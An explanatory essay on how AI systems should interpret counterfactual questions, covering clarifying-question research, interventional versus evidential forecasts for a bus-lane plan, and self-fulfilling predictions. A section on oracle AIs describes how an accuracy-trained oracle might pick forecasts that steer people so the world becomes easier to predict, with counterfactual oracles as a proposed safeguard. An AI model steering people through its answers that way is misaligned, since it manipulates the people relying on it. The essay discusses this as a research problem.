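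Let *L* be 10 and *c* be 1. When *p* is 0.7, guessing has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is more than *c*, so the chatbot should ask. When *p* is 0.95, the expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so it should answer. The two options are equally good when *p* is 0.9.

This simple version assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. Suppose the timing reading has a probability of 0.95, but answering "no" to someone who meant the organised reading has a loss of 40, because she would stop trying to improve her applications. The expected loss from saying "no" is then 0.05 × 40 = 2, and the chatbot should ask after all.

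Many systems ask whenever their confidence is below a fixed level. But the right level depends on the stakes. If the penalty for a wrong answer were only 1 for Maya, a question that also carried a penalty of 1 would never be worth asking. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared fixed levels with a more general form of the rule, in which an assistant asks a question only if the expected improvement in its final choice exceeds the penalty for asking. One test was a guessing game that mixed low-stakes rounds about animals, worth 1 point for a correct answer, with medical diagnoses worth 10. With a small penalty for each question, the rule scored 14.14 and the best fixed level scored 11.49. Across the tasks and penalties they tested, the rule equalled or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons.

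The rule also helps to choose between questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a picture of a family at breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The table probably matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. Similarly, asking Maya which company she applied to would reduce the chatbot's uncertainty about her situation but wouldn't help it choose a reading.

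People seem to roughly follow this rule. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, asked 125 people how a bartender should answer "What drinks do you have?" Sometimes customers were equally likely to want cocktails or soft drinks, and sometimes they almost certainly wanted one of the two. Uncertainty about what the customer wanted made participants more likely to ask a question when the bar had four drinks of each kind, and more likely to list everything when it had only two of each.

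A second experiment used instructions, such as a friend's request to get a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. People were more inclined to ask when there was any doubt about which cabinet the friend meant, but no more so with three cabinets than with two. The simple rule would predict more asking with three, since a guess is then more likely to be wrong. People were also more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, though this effect was smaller. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people first decide whether they know enough to act, and only then weigh the particular actions.

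### Stating an assumption or answering both

The chatbot has more options than guessing and asking. It could reply to Maya in any of these ways:

- Guess: "No."
- Ask: "Do you mean with the same letter, or would you also have had time to check it?"
- State its assumption: "Not with the same letter."
- Answer both: "Not with the same letter, because they opened everything after the deadline. But if you'd also had time to fix the mistakes, probably."

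To compare these, suppose Maya loses 0.2 by reading the stated assumption and 0.6 by reading the double answer. Suppose also that if the stated assumption is wrong, she notices and asks again, which reduces the loss from 10 to 2.

| Reply | Expected cost when *p* = 0.7 | Expected cost when *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 3 | 0.5 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 |
| State the assumption | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Answer both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

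With these numbers, the chatbot should answer both readings when *p* is 0.7 and state its assumption when *p* is 0.95. It shouldn't ask in either case, although asking beats guessing in the first column. But stating the assumption works only if Maya notices it. If she overlooked it half the time, the expected loss from stating it when *p* is 0.7 would rise to 2, which is worse than asking.

Answering both is cheap here because there are only two readings and each answer takes one sentence. It would be less attractive if there were six readings, or if Maya were listening to the reply while driving. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, build such differences into a score:

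score = accuracy − α × (number of clarifying questions) − β × (number of words in the answer).

A high α suits someone who dislikes being questioned, and a high β suits someone with a small screen. An extra answer of *m* words is worth including if it raises the expected accuracy by more than β*m*.

Sometimes the chatbot doesn't need to know which reading Maya meant. If the employer had promised the job to someone else before placing the advert, she would not have got it on either reading, so *L* is zero and the chatbot can just tell her that she wouldn't have got it. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) makes this part of its definition by counting two ways of clarifying a question as equivalent if they lead to the same answer.

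For counterfactuals, though, we should compare whole answers, not just "yes" or "no". Suppose nobody had promised the job, but another applicant was so good that even a flawless letter from Maya would have failed. The answer is "no" on both readings. Someone who meant the timing reading wants to hear that the date made no difference, while someone who meant the organised reading wants to hear that Maya's letter wasn't the only problem. A bare "no" might lead the second person to conclude that careful letters are a waste of time.

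### What chatbots do

Most research on clarifying questions concerns other kinds of ambiguity, such as which of two people with the same name a user means. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One example is "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. They first asked the models to answer each question, then separately asked them to judge whether it was ambiguous.

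| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions to which it responded with a clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but don't act on it. The last column shows that the models rarely asked for clarification. The evidence that they recognised ambiguity is weaker, because most of them also judged many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o judged more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked most often, asked slightly more often about clear questions (5.4 per cent) than about ambiguous ones. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even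 less, although the passages did not show what the user meant.

In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also usually tried to answer straight away when given no special instructions. Each model talked with a program playing a user, which had a list of what the user really wanted. If the model asked about something on the list, the program told it, and if the model made a wrong assumption, the program corrected it.

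Dutta and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 different instructions. These are the results for ambiguous factual questions, from the same collection that Su and Cardie used:

| Instruction | Correct in the end | Average turns | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Repeated questions per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Ask whenever you detect ambiguity | 59.8% | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 |
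| Advice based on past mistakes | 64.7% | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 |

Telling the model to ask about every ambiguity reduced its wrong assumptions by about two thirds, but made conversations more than twice as long and did not make the final answers more accurate. The model kept returning to matters the user had already settled. Results were similar for database queries. For charts, accuracy rose slightly, from 69.5 to 70.1 per cent. The advice in the last row, which came from a review of 600 earlier conversations, produced the largest share of conversations with no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

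These results may make guessing look safer than it would be for Maya. The simulated user corrected every wrong assumption, so a bad guess usually added only another turn. Someone who asks how many goals Ronaldo scored can often see from the reply that the chatbot chose the wrong Ronaldo. But if Maya hears only "No", she can't tell which reading the chatbot chose, so she has no reason to correct it.

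Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that asking often adds little when a user can correct the answer afterwards. Of the methods they compared in that setting, only their own, which estimates the value of a question before asking it, needed fewer questions and corrections in total. In their tests, ordinary reasoning models generally asked less when allowed to think for longer, perhaps because they spent the extra effort improving an answer to the reading they had already chosen.

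Training can make models choose more sensibly. Berant and colleagues told models the values of α and β in the score. Models given only instructions and examples did not adapt to these values, even when they reasoned step by step first. After training on their own highest-scoring conversations, the models did adapt, including to values they had not seen. Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant by deleting details from full descriptions of pictures and rewarding it for recovering them by asking questions. They tested it with 76 people, whereas most of the other studies used only simulated users. People using the trained assistant got pictures closer to the ones they were trying to match and answered fewer questions.

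Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to answer several readings of a question at once. The model replies with a list that pairs each answer with its interpretation, much like the double answer to Maya. Training rewarded the model for covering as many of the correct answers as possible when a question was ambiguous, and penalised extra answers when it was clear.

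On ambiguous questions about short passages, the trained model gave all the correct answers 61 per cent of the time, against about 46 per cent for the same model with instructions alone. On ambiguous database requests, the figure rose from 4 to 74 per cent. People who checked a sample of the replies judged that about nine in ten interpretations fitted the answers given with them. But the model still gave too many answers to clear questions about passages, where only 41 per cent of its answers matched the correct one. A chatbot with this habit might offer Maya two readings of "When was the deadline?"

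Saparina and Lapata's model also came closer to the correct answers than an earlier system that asks clarifying questions (83 against 75 on a measure of similarity). The two systems use different underlying models, so the format of the reply may not explain the difference. In further tests, Saparina and Lapata found no alternative, including clarifying questions, that did better.

How ambiguous a question is also depends on what the chatbot knows. Tang and colleagues give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. Only a model that knows both answers has a reason to ask which film the user means. To find out which answers a model knows, they have it list possible answers, write a clearer version of the question for each, and answer each version several times. They keep an answer if the model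 gives it consistently. The model should give the answer if only one remains, ask if several do, and say that it doesn't know if none do.

In most of the tests, this worked better than telling the model to choose between answering, asking and admitting ignorance. Several existing measures of ambiguity did little better than chance at predicting whether a particular model knew more than one answer. But the method shows only what a model can do with its own knowledge. A chatbot that can generate only the timing reading would have nothing to ask Maya, and would confidently answer "no" even if she meant the organised reading.

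### Why counterfactual questions may be different

No published study seems to test whether a chatbot can tell which reading of a counterfactual its user intends, or whether it asks when it can't tell. CoBe, the benchmark with the surgeon and the fracture, treats one reading as correct, so a model can't earn marks by asking. Wang and colleagues note that researchers have done little work on open counterfactual questions that leave much unsaid. They required clear suppositions for WhatIfBench, but these don't settle the reading, since "if I had applied earlier" still leaves open what happens to the letter.

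The existing results may not apply to such questions. Su and Cardie sort ambiguities into types such as an unspecified date, a shared name or an unclear region, but none of their six main types covers which facts to hold fixed. A model can learn that many people are called Ronaldo by reading about them, but it can't find the possible readings of the question about Maya in a list of facts about her application. The question also has more than two readings, since she might have applied earlier because a friend told her about the job, and that friend might also have recommended her.

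Users may also find it harder to answer a clarifying question about a counterfactual. Someone who asks about Ronaldo knows which one they mean, but Maya may never have considered whether her letter would have been different. If so, she has no settled intention for the chatbot to discover, and the clarifying question could even create one. In the experiments modelled on the firing squad, people backtracked more when the first question was about the earlier cause. Similarly, if the chatbot asks, "Would you have been more organised?", Maya may start to think about her habits when she had been wondering about the date. Asking what she is trying to decide would be less likely to push her towards one reading.

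The chatbot might also know which reading is intended but lack a fact it needs to answer. For example, it could know that Maya meant the same letter but be unable to answer because the advert didn't say when the employer would open the applications. It should then ask about the employer's procedure, or say how the answer depends on it. A study that counted every question from the chatbot as a sign of recognising ambiguity would wrongly include questions about missing facts.

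Saparina and Lapata's training needs only several valid answers to each question, which researchers could collect by asking many people about Maya. But people may disagree about a counterfactual because they hold different facts fixed, because they guess differently about the employer, or because some of them reason badly. The researchers would have to ask people for their reasons before treating each answer as a separate reading.

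The method Pranav M R and colleagues used for pictures could test this directly. We would start with full requests, such as "I'm deciding whether to send my next application on the first day. Would this letter have got me the job if it had arrived a week earlier?" We would then remove the purpose and the mention of the letter, and see whether the chatbot's final advice suited the original request. Half the requests should have the timing reading and half the organised one, so that always choosing the same reading would do no better than chance. The test should also include cases where both readings lead to the same advice, with a small penalty for asking, to show whether the chatbot can tell when a clarifying question isn't worth Maya's time.

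## "What would happen if we carried out this plan?": the readings and the cost of choosing wrongly

Maya's question was about one job application. A city that asks an AI about a transport plan may spend millions because of the answer.

Suppose the plan is to replace the parking spaces on the main roads with bus lanes, and that it succeeds if bus journeys rise by a fifth within two years. Success is much likelier if residents support the plan, because otherwise drivers will park in the lanes and the next council may scrap them. Support also makes the council likelier to adopt the plan in the first place. The mayor asks an AI, "What would happen if we carried out this plan?", and the AI uses these invented probabilities:

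| | Residents support the plan | Residents don't support it |
|---|---|---|
| How likely this is | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Chance that the council adopts the plan | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the plan succeeds once adopted | 0.9 | 0.3 |

On the decree reading, somebody imposes the plan and today's politics stay as they are. This is an intervention on adoption, so adoption gives no evidence about support. The probability of success is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48.

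On the ordinary-politics reading, the council adopts the plan in the way councils usually do, which is evidence that residents support it:

1. The probability that residents support the plan and the council adopts it is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The probability that the council adopts it without support is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035.
2. The total probability of adoption is 0.275, so the probability of support given adoption is 0.24 / 0.275, or about 0.87.
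3. The probability of success is therefore 0.87 × 0.9 + 0.13 × 0.3, or about 0.82.

The 0.48 is an average over two kinds of city, because the AI doesn't know which kind this one is. If a poll shows that residents oppose the plan, and we hold their opposition fixed, the probability of success is 0.30. Treating adoption as evidence of support then makes no difference, because the AI already knows that residents oppose the plan. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) shows that, in general, the two methods agree if the model knows the full situation and nothing unobserved affects both the action and the outcome.

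A backtracking speaker could still set the poll aside and say that if the council adopted the plan, people would have come to support it. Lucas and Kemp's formula lets us do this by degrees. If we copy the actual lack of support with probability 0.5 and otherwise draw a new value, the answer is about 0.74.

### Who needs which answer

Suppose success is worth €100 million to the city and the plan costs €60 million whether or not it works. A mayor who can impose the plan by decree should do so only if the probability of success is above 0.6. At 0.48, she should expect to lose €12 million, or €30 million if the poll shows no support. If the AI tells her the probability is 0.82, she will expect to gain €22 million.

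A bus manufacturer needs the higher figure. It is considering a contract that takes effect only if the council adopts the plan and is profitable only if the plan succeeds. The manufacturer has no influence on the council's decision, so if the contract takes effect, the council will have voted for the plan in the usual way. An answer of 0.48 might lead the manufacturer to turn down a good deal.

The interventional answer, which researchers often say planners need, is the right one when the "if" clause describes the planner's own action. *Outcome-Aware Agents* describes planning this way, as asking what will happen "if I take this action in this state". But the clause may describe something else. In the manufacturer's case, the action is signing the contract, while the question is about what the council does.

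The mayor may be in a similar position. Suppose she can't impose the plan and can only put it to the council. The chance that the council adopts it is 0.275, and the city pays only if it does. Her expected gain from calling the vote is 0.275 × (0.82 × 100 − 60), or about €6 million. She should therefore call the vote, even though imposing the plan would be a mistake. If the AI takes "we" to mean the mayor acting alone and answers 0.48, she may drop a plan that was worth proposing.

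A campaigner who asks the same question may want to know what it would take to get the plan adopted. The useful answer is then a backtracking one, that residents would have to support the plan. As with Maya, the AI could ask what the question is for or give both figures with their assumptions.

### What the records can't tell us

Suppose the AI learned about such plans from the records of 2,000 cities that match our probabilities exactly. Of these, 550 adopted the plan, and it succeeded in 453 of them, or 82 per cent. An AI that only looks up what happened after adoption will give this figure to everyone, including a mayor who can impose the plan by decree.

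*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) warns that a predictor trained on observations is not automatically a model of interventions. To be one, it needs enough examples of the action and a good argument that the comparison is causal. Only 70 of the 550 cities adopted the plan without support, and if the records don't mention support, the AI can't identify those 70.

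Even records that mention support may not be enough. Perhaps people came to like the bus lanes after using them. A decree would then win people over too, and the interventional answer would also be 0.82. The 2,000 records fit both explanations unless they include polls taken before the vote.

### Deliberating about your own choice

A mayor who thinks, "If I imposed the plan, that would mean people supported it," is making a strange mistake. Pruss (2026) gives an extreme version in *Action-guiding counterfactuals*. Alice is by nature unable to lie and knows everything about human affairs. When you ask her whether there is any poverty, she reasons that if she said there was none, there would be none, because she says only what is true. A world without poverty would be better, so she says there is none.

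This is absurd, but it is hard to say where Alice goes wrong. In every possible world where she says there is no poverty, there is none, so her counterfactual is true on any similarity ordering. We want her to think that if she said it, she would be lying. But it is impossible for her to lie, and a counterfactual with a possible antecedent and an impossible consequent seems bound to be false.

Pruss suggests that when we deliberate, we hold fixed the true "dependency hypotheses", a term from decision theory for facts about how outcomes depend on what we do. These normally include present facts, unless we are deciding how to use a time machine. Alice should therefore hold fixed that there is poverty, and the mayor should hold fixed whatever support there is.

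However, Alice's own traits seem to be dependency hypotheses too. If there is poverty, and she knows it and never lies, then supposing that she denies it leads to a contradiction. Pruss considers ranking facts about the agent's character below the other hypotheses, so that we give up Alice's honesty and keep the poverty. In Jim's case, we would give up his pride and keep the quarrel, which agrees with Lewis's standard resolution. But Pruss calls the ranking "rather ad hoc", and it doesn't help when we ask Alice whether she can lie. The only relevant facts are then about her own traits, so none ranks above the others, and it is unclear how she could work out that she should say no.

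The ranking can also mislead the mayor. Suppose she is cautious and has never imposed an unpopular plan. To imagine her imposing this one, we have to set her caution aside briefly. But if we ignore it altogether, we will overlook that she would probably remove the bus lanes after the first protest.

### When people read the answer

So far we have assumed that the AI's answer has no effect on the plan. But if the mayor publishes the answer, residents may change their minds. Suppose that a published forecast above 0.6 raises the probability of support to 0.85, that a lower one reduces it to 0.1, and that the mayor will impose the plan either way.

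| Published forecast | Probability of support | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 0.48 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The forecast of 0.48 is right only if residents never see it. If the mayor published a forecast of either 0.36 or 0.81, it would turn out to be right.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, discusses this problem for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. If a widely trusted oracle predicts that share prices will rise or fall, people buy or sell accordingly and make the prediction come true. An oracle trained to be accurate might choose the prediction that makes the world easiest to predict. For the bus lanes, that would be 0.81, because the outcome is then less uncertain than at 0.36. This suits the mayor, but if a pessimistic forecast made failure almost certain, the same training would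 favour that forecast.

One proposed solution is a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. We hide a small random share of its answers until the events have happened, and train it only on those answers. It can't predict which answers we will hide, so it should learn to answer every question as if nobody would read the answer.

Rubi and Johannes point out that the answer may leak anyway, for instance if people ask the same question again in different words. Two oracles can also influence each other. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind each ask their own oracle about the price of computer chips, each oracle's prediction leaves out the effect of its own answer but assumes that people will read the other's. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* discusses the same worry. We could ask an oracle about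 a world where nobody can build oracles, but that world may be too different from ours for the answer to be useful, and nobody knows how to train for it.

A hidden-answer forecast is also correct only if it stays hidden. The mayor can rely on 0.48 if she keeps it to herself, but the probability of success falls to 0.36 if she prints it in a leaflet.

### Telling a juror to forget

The mayor might ask her question after the council has rejected the plan. The AI has read about the vote in the newspaper, so it has to imagine something it knows to be false.

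Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, discusses a similar problem in *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* A man is on trial for murder, and a journalist giving evidence blurts out that he once took part in a gang brawl. The judge tells the jury to act as if he had not. A juror could try to obey in four ways:

| Kind of counterfactual | What the juror does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
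| Causal | Supposes there was no brawl and cuts the brawl's links to its causes | The juror must explain why the journalist and the judge spoke as if it had happened |
| Evidential | Supposes there was no brawl and cuts no links | The juror must also explain the man's gang tattoo, since everyone in the gang took part |
| Closest world | Also supposes that nobody mentioned a brawl and that he has no tattoo | The juror needs some measure of closeness |
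| Closest model | Reasons like a juror who knows much less about him | The juror has to decide what to forget |

With the causal kind, the most likely explanation for the remarks in court may be a conspiracy against the accused, which would suggest he is innocent of the murder. The judge clearly didn't mean that. The evidential kind might lead the juror to imagine a mad tattooist who attacks people in their sleep.

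The juror infers a conspiracy only because he or she supposes there was no brawl but keeps the actual remarks as evidence. Pearl's method for the firing squad recomputes everything after the change, so without a brawl the journalist would have had nothing to blurt out. In the same way, the AI should suppose that the newspaper would have reported the plan's adoption, not that the reporter lied.

Pearl's method keeps the tattoo if the man joined the gang before the brawl. If the brawl was his initiation, it came before his membership, and the method doesn't keep the tattoo. Armstrong considers this a weakness of causal counterfactuals, because people can often draw the arrows in either direction. In the tattoo case, though, the direction depends on whether he joined before the brawl or through it, which the jury could find out.

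The closest model deals with people whose knowledge makes something hard to suppose. Most of us can easily suppose that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago, but a palaeontologist knows the figure is about 66 million, so the supposition conflicts with a lifetime of evidence. What the palaeontologist should set aside depends on why we are asking. If a television presenter gave the wrong date and we want to imagine that the presenter is reliable, the palaeontologist can ignore the fossils altogether. A juror who knows that the accused was in a brawl should just leave it out when judging his character, because the juror's purpose is to give him a fair trial.

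It is also unclear what the supposition changes. In physics, we can rearrange some particles and use the laws to work out what happens next, but "the council adopted the plan" doesn't describe a particular arrangement of particles. If we change only the count in the minutes, a clerk may discover the mistake. If we change which hands went up, some councillors will be surprised by their own votes. If we change what the councillors believed, we have to decide when and why they came to believe it.

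The mayor probably has none of these changes in mind. She thinks of the vote as a single thing that could have gone the other way. On this argument, everyday counterfactuals depend on the asker's own concepts, and even an AI with a perfect model of physics would have to learn them. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that people's causal models depend on their standpoint, so choosing the most similar worlds has ethical consequences. A shopkeeper may think of the plan as removing parking, and a passenger may think of it as speeding up buses. Some answers are still better than others, because once we know which change the mayor means, the probability of success is either 0.48 or 0.82.

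### Judging somebody else's choice

An auditor might later ask whether the mayor should have imposed the plan. In the 2015 post *Third-person counterfactuals*, Benja Fallenstein calls a counterfactual first-person if you consider it while deciding what to do yourself, and third-person if you consider it while judging whether someone else should have acted differently.

Fallenstein proposes a way to answer third-person questions in formal logic. An action leads to an outcome if we can prove that the outcome occurs if the agent takes the action, and we can't prove that the agent doesn't take it. The second condition is needed because "if" here is the material conditional, so anything follows from a false antecedent, as with Goodman's butter. If we could prove that the mayor never imposes unpopular plans, we could also prove both that if the mayor imposes one, it succeeds, and that if the mayor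 imposes one, it fails.

In such a case, the method can't tell us what would have happened. The same is true if we can't prove that any particular outcome follows. Having no answer is better than a confident mistake, but the auditor learns nothing, while a causal model would give 0.30. Fallenstein also warned that the method sometimes gives a definite answer that seems wrong.

The post distinguishes two questions: whether a different action by the same agent would have been better, and whether another agent would have done better. A bolder mayor might have imposed the plan and stood by it through the protests, but that doesn't show that this mayor would have succeeded by imposing it.

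An auditor usually also knows how things turned out. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) explains why this matters with the example of a boat that an unseen current pushes off course. Before the trip, we can only predict where each heading would take the boat on average. Afterward, we can ask where another heading would have taken it in the same current, and the answer "separates bad decisions from bad luck".

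Records of past trips alone can't settle this, however many we have. Suppose luck is a number *U* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and heading east gives the result *U*. Heading west might also give *U*, or it might give 1 − *U*. The records look the same either way, because each trip has only one heading. But if we went east and got 0.9, west would have given 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

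If the current simply adds to the effect of the heading, though, we can correct the ordinary prediction:

estimated result of the other action = actual result + predicted result of the other action − predicted result of the actual action.

Suppose the model predicted that car traffic would fall by 5 per cent with the plan and rise by 2 per cent without it, and the city then carried out the plan. Traffic fell by 9 per cent, in a year when fuel prices jumped. Without the plan, the change would have been −9 + 2 − (−5) = −2 per cent, so the auditor should credit the plan with 7 points of the fall. This works only if higher fuel prices have the same effect on traffic with and without the bus lanes. If they make people leave their cars at home only when there is a fast bus, the estimate is wrong.

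In four simulated physical systems, the models explained 38–46 per cent of the variation in the true counterfactual results without this correction and 86–96 per cent with it. As expected, the correction worked poorly when the hidden disturbance changed the action's effect.

### How much slower, and since when?

Courts also judge other people's choices, and AI may soon supply simulations for them to consider. Kirfel, MacCoun and colleagues (2025), in *When AI meets counterfactuals*, consider systems that would reconstruct a road accident from evidence such as security-camera footage, then simulate what would have happened if, for example, the driver had not been speeding. An earlier version of their paper, *Anticipating the risks and benefits of counterfactual world simulation models*, raises the question of how much slower the simulated car should go, and from what point.

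Both choices can change who gets the blame. Suppose a car is doing 40 mph in a 30 mph zone when a pedestrian steps out 35 metres ahead. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car needs 1.5*v* + *v*²/14 metres to stop, where *v* is its initial speed in metres per second. That is 50 metres at 40 mph, 41 at 35 mph and 33 at 30 mph. The car would still have hit the pedestrian if the driver had been going 5 mph slower, but at the speed limit it would have stopped just in time.

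Kirfel and colleagues suggest choosing the speed by making the smallest change that makes the supposition true, which here means 30 mph. They also mention using the most normal speed, or showing several speeds. They suggest slowing the car from the point where the limit begins, but this timing can give badly wrong answers. Suppose the limit began a kilometre before the car's position when the pedestrian stepped out. If the driver had done 39 mph over that kilometre, the car would have been 25 metres further back when she stepped out, and could have stopped. But at 60 mph it would already have passed her, so by the same reasoning the driver could have avoided the accident by speeding more. To find out whether the speed was dangerous, we should hold fixed where the car was when she stepped out.

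The defence could leave the car alone and simulate a pedestrian who looks up from her phone. The accident might be avoidable in both simulations, but a jury that sees only one of them may blame only one person. Kirfel and colleagues want the simulated behaviour to be reasonable for the person concerned, allowing for poor eyesight, for example. They also propose letting each side run the other's simulation with different assumptions. This seems a good safeguard, because it would quickly expose the trick with the 39 mph car. They worry that viewers may otherwise believe a video simply because it looks real.

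Existing video models show that the worry is justified. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested two models that generate video from a car's camera view. In a typical case, another car emerges from a side street, and the question is what the camera would have recorded if the driver of the car carrying it had accelerated. The other car would still have emerged, but the models received only the footage from before it appeared, and their videos often left it out. A lawyer could use such a video to argue that accelerating would have been safe.

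Zhang and colleagues used a simulator to replay 186 cases with the alternative driving, so they knew what should have appeared. The models averaged between 0.24 and 0.38 on a scale where 0 means the event is missing and 1 means it matches the replay. When the researchers gave them the later footage, adjusted to the new camera position, the averages rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. The videos made without that footage had looked smooth, so a viewer could not tell from their quality that a car was missing.

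*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls the requirement to keep such background events the "same-world constraint". It is harder to meet in a simulation than in ordinary speech. Gan (2025), in *Can simulations aid counterfactual reasoning?*, notes that "If a vehicle had decelerated, snow would have been white" is true on the usual understanding of counterfactuals. We hold the colour of snow fixed without thinking about it, but a traffic simulation may contain no snow.

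### Why nobody notices

Suppose the AI tells the mayor that the plan has a 0.82 chance of success, she imposes it, and it fails. She can blame bad luck, since the forecast allowed an 18 per cent chance of failure. Under the correct figure of 0.48, failure was only about three times as likely as she thought. The AI's record elsewhere will also look excellent, because most cities that adopt such plans have public support. If she hears 0.48 and decides not to call a vote, there will be no result to compare with the forecast.

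A medical forecast can even look more accurate because acting on it harmed patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with advanced cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. The hospital builds a model to predict who will live longest and treats only those patients. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would help most.

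Suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and with radiotherapy 50 per cent of them survive for six months, compared with 70 per cent of the others. Under the new policy, the patients with fast-growing tumours go untreated, and their survival falls to 30 per cent. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. This rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because survival now differs more between the two groups. The model predicted how long patients with fast-growing tumours live when the hospital treats everyone, but the doctors needed to know what would happen if they stopped treating them.

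Comparing the predicted percentages with actual survival would reveal a change, since the model predicted 50 per cent survival and only 30 per cent survived. But this comparison alone can't show whether the change is bad. If doctors use a forecast to give extra treatment to high-risk patients and the treatment works, the forecast also turns out wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the simple setting they study, a model whose percentages are right both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to anyone's outcome.

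Withholding a treatment also hides later improvements in it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a rule that denies blood-oxygenating machines to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. If the machines improve enough to save some of these patients, the hospital won't find out, because it never uses the machines on them.

Asking the AI again may not help either. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) put 40 questions about the effects of real policies to four language models, in several wordings and ten times each. Of the 8,000 answers, 79.6 per cent were right, ranging from 67.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 96.3 per cent for GPT-5.2. In one of the hardest cases, a day-care centre began fining parents who collected their children late, and more parents then came late. Taking the most common of the ten answers raised the overall score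 only to 80.5 per cent, because the models tended to repeat their mistakes.

Those were mistakes about what a policy does, but an AI that always treats adoption as evidence would be just as consistent. The mayor could ask it how likely public support would be if the city carried out the plan. If the answer is 87 per cent, the AI has assumed the council adopted the plan in the usual way, and she shouldn't rely on its forecast for a decree.
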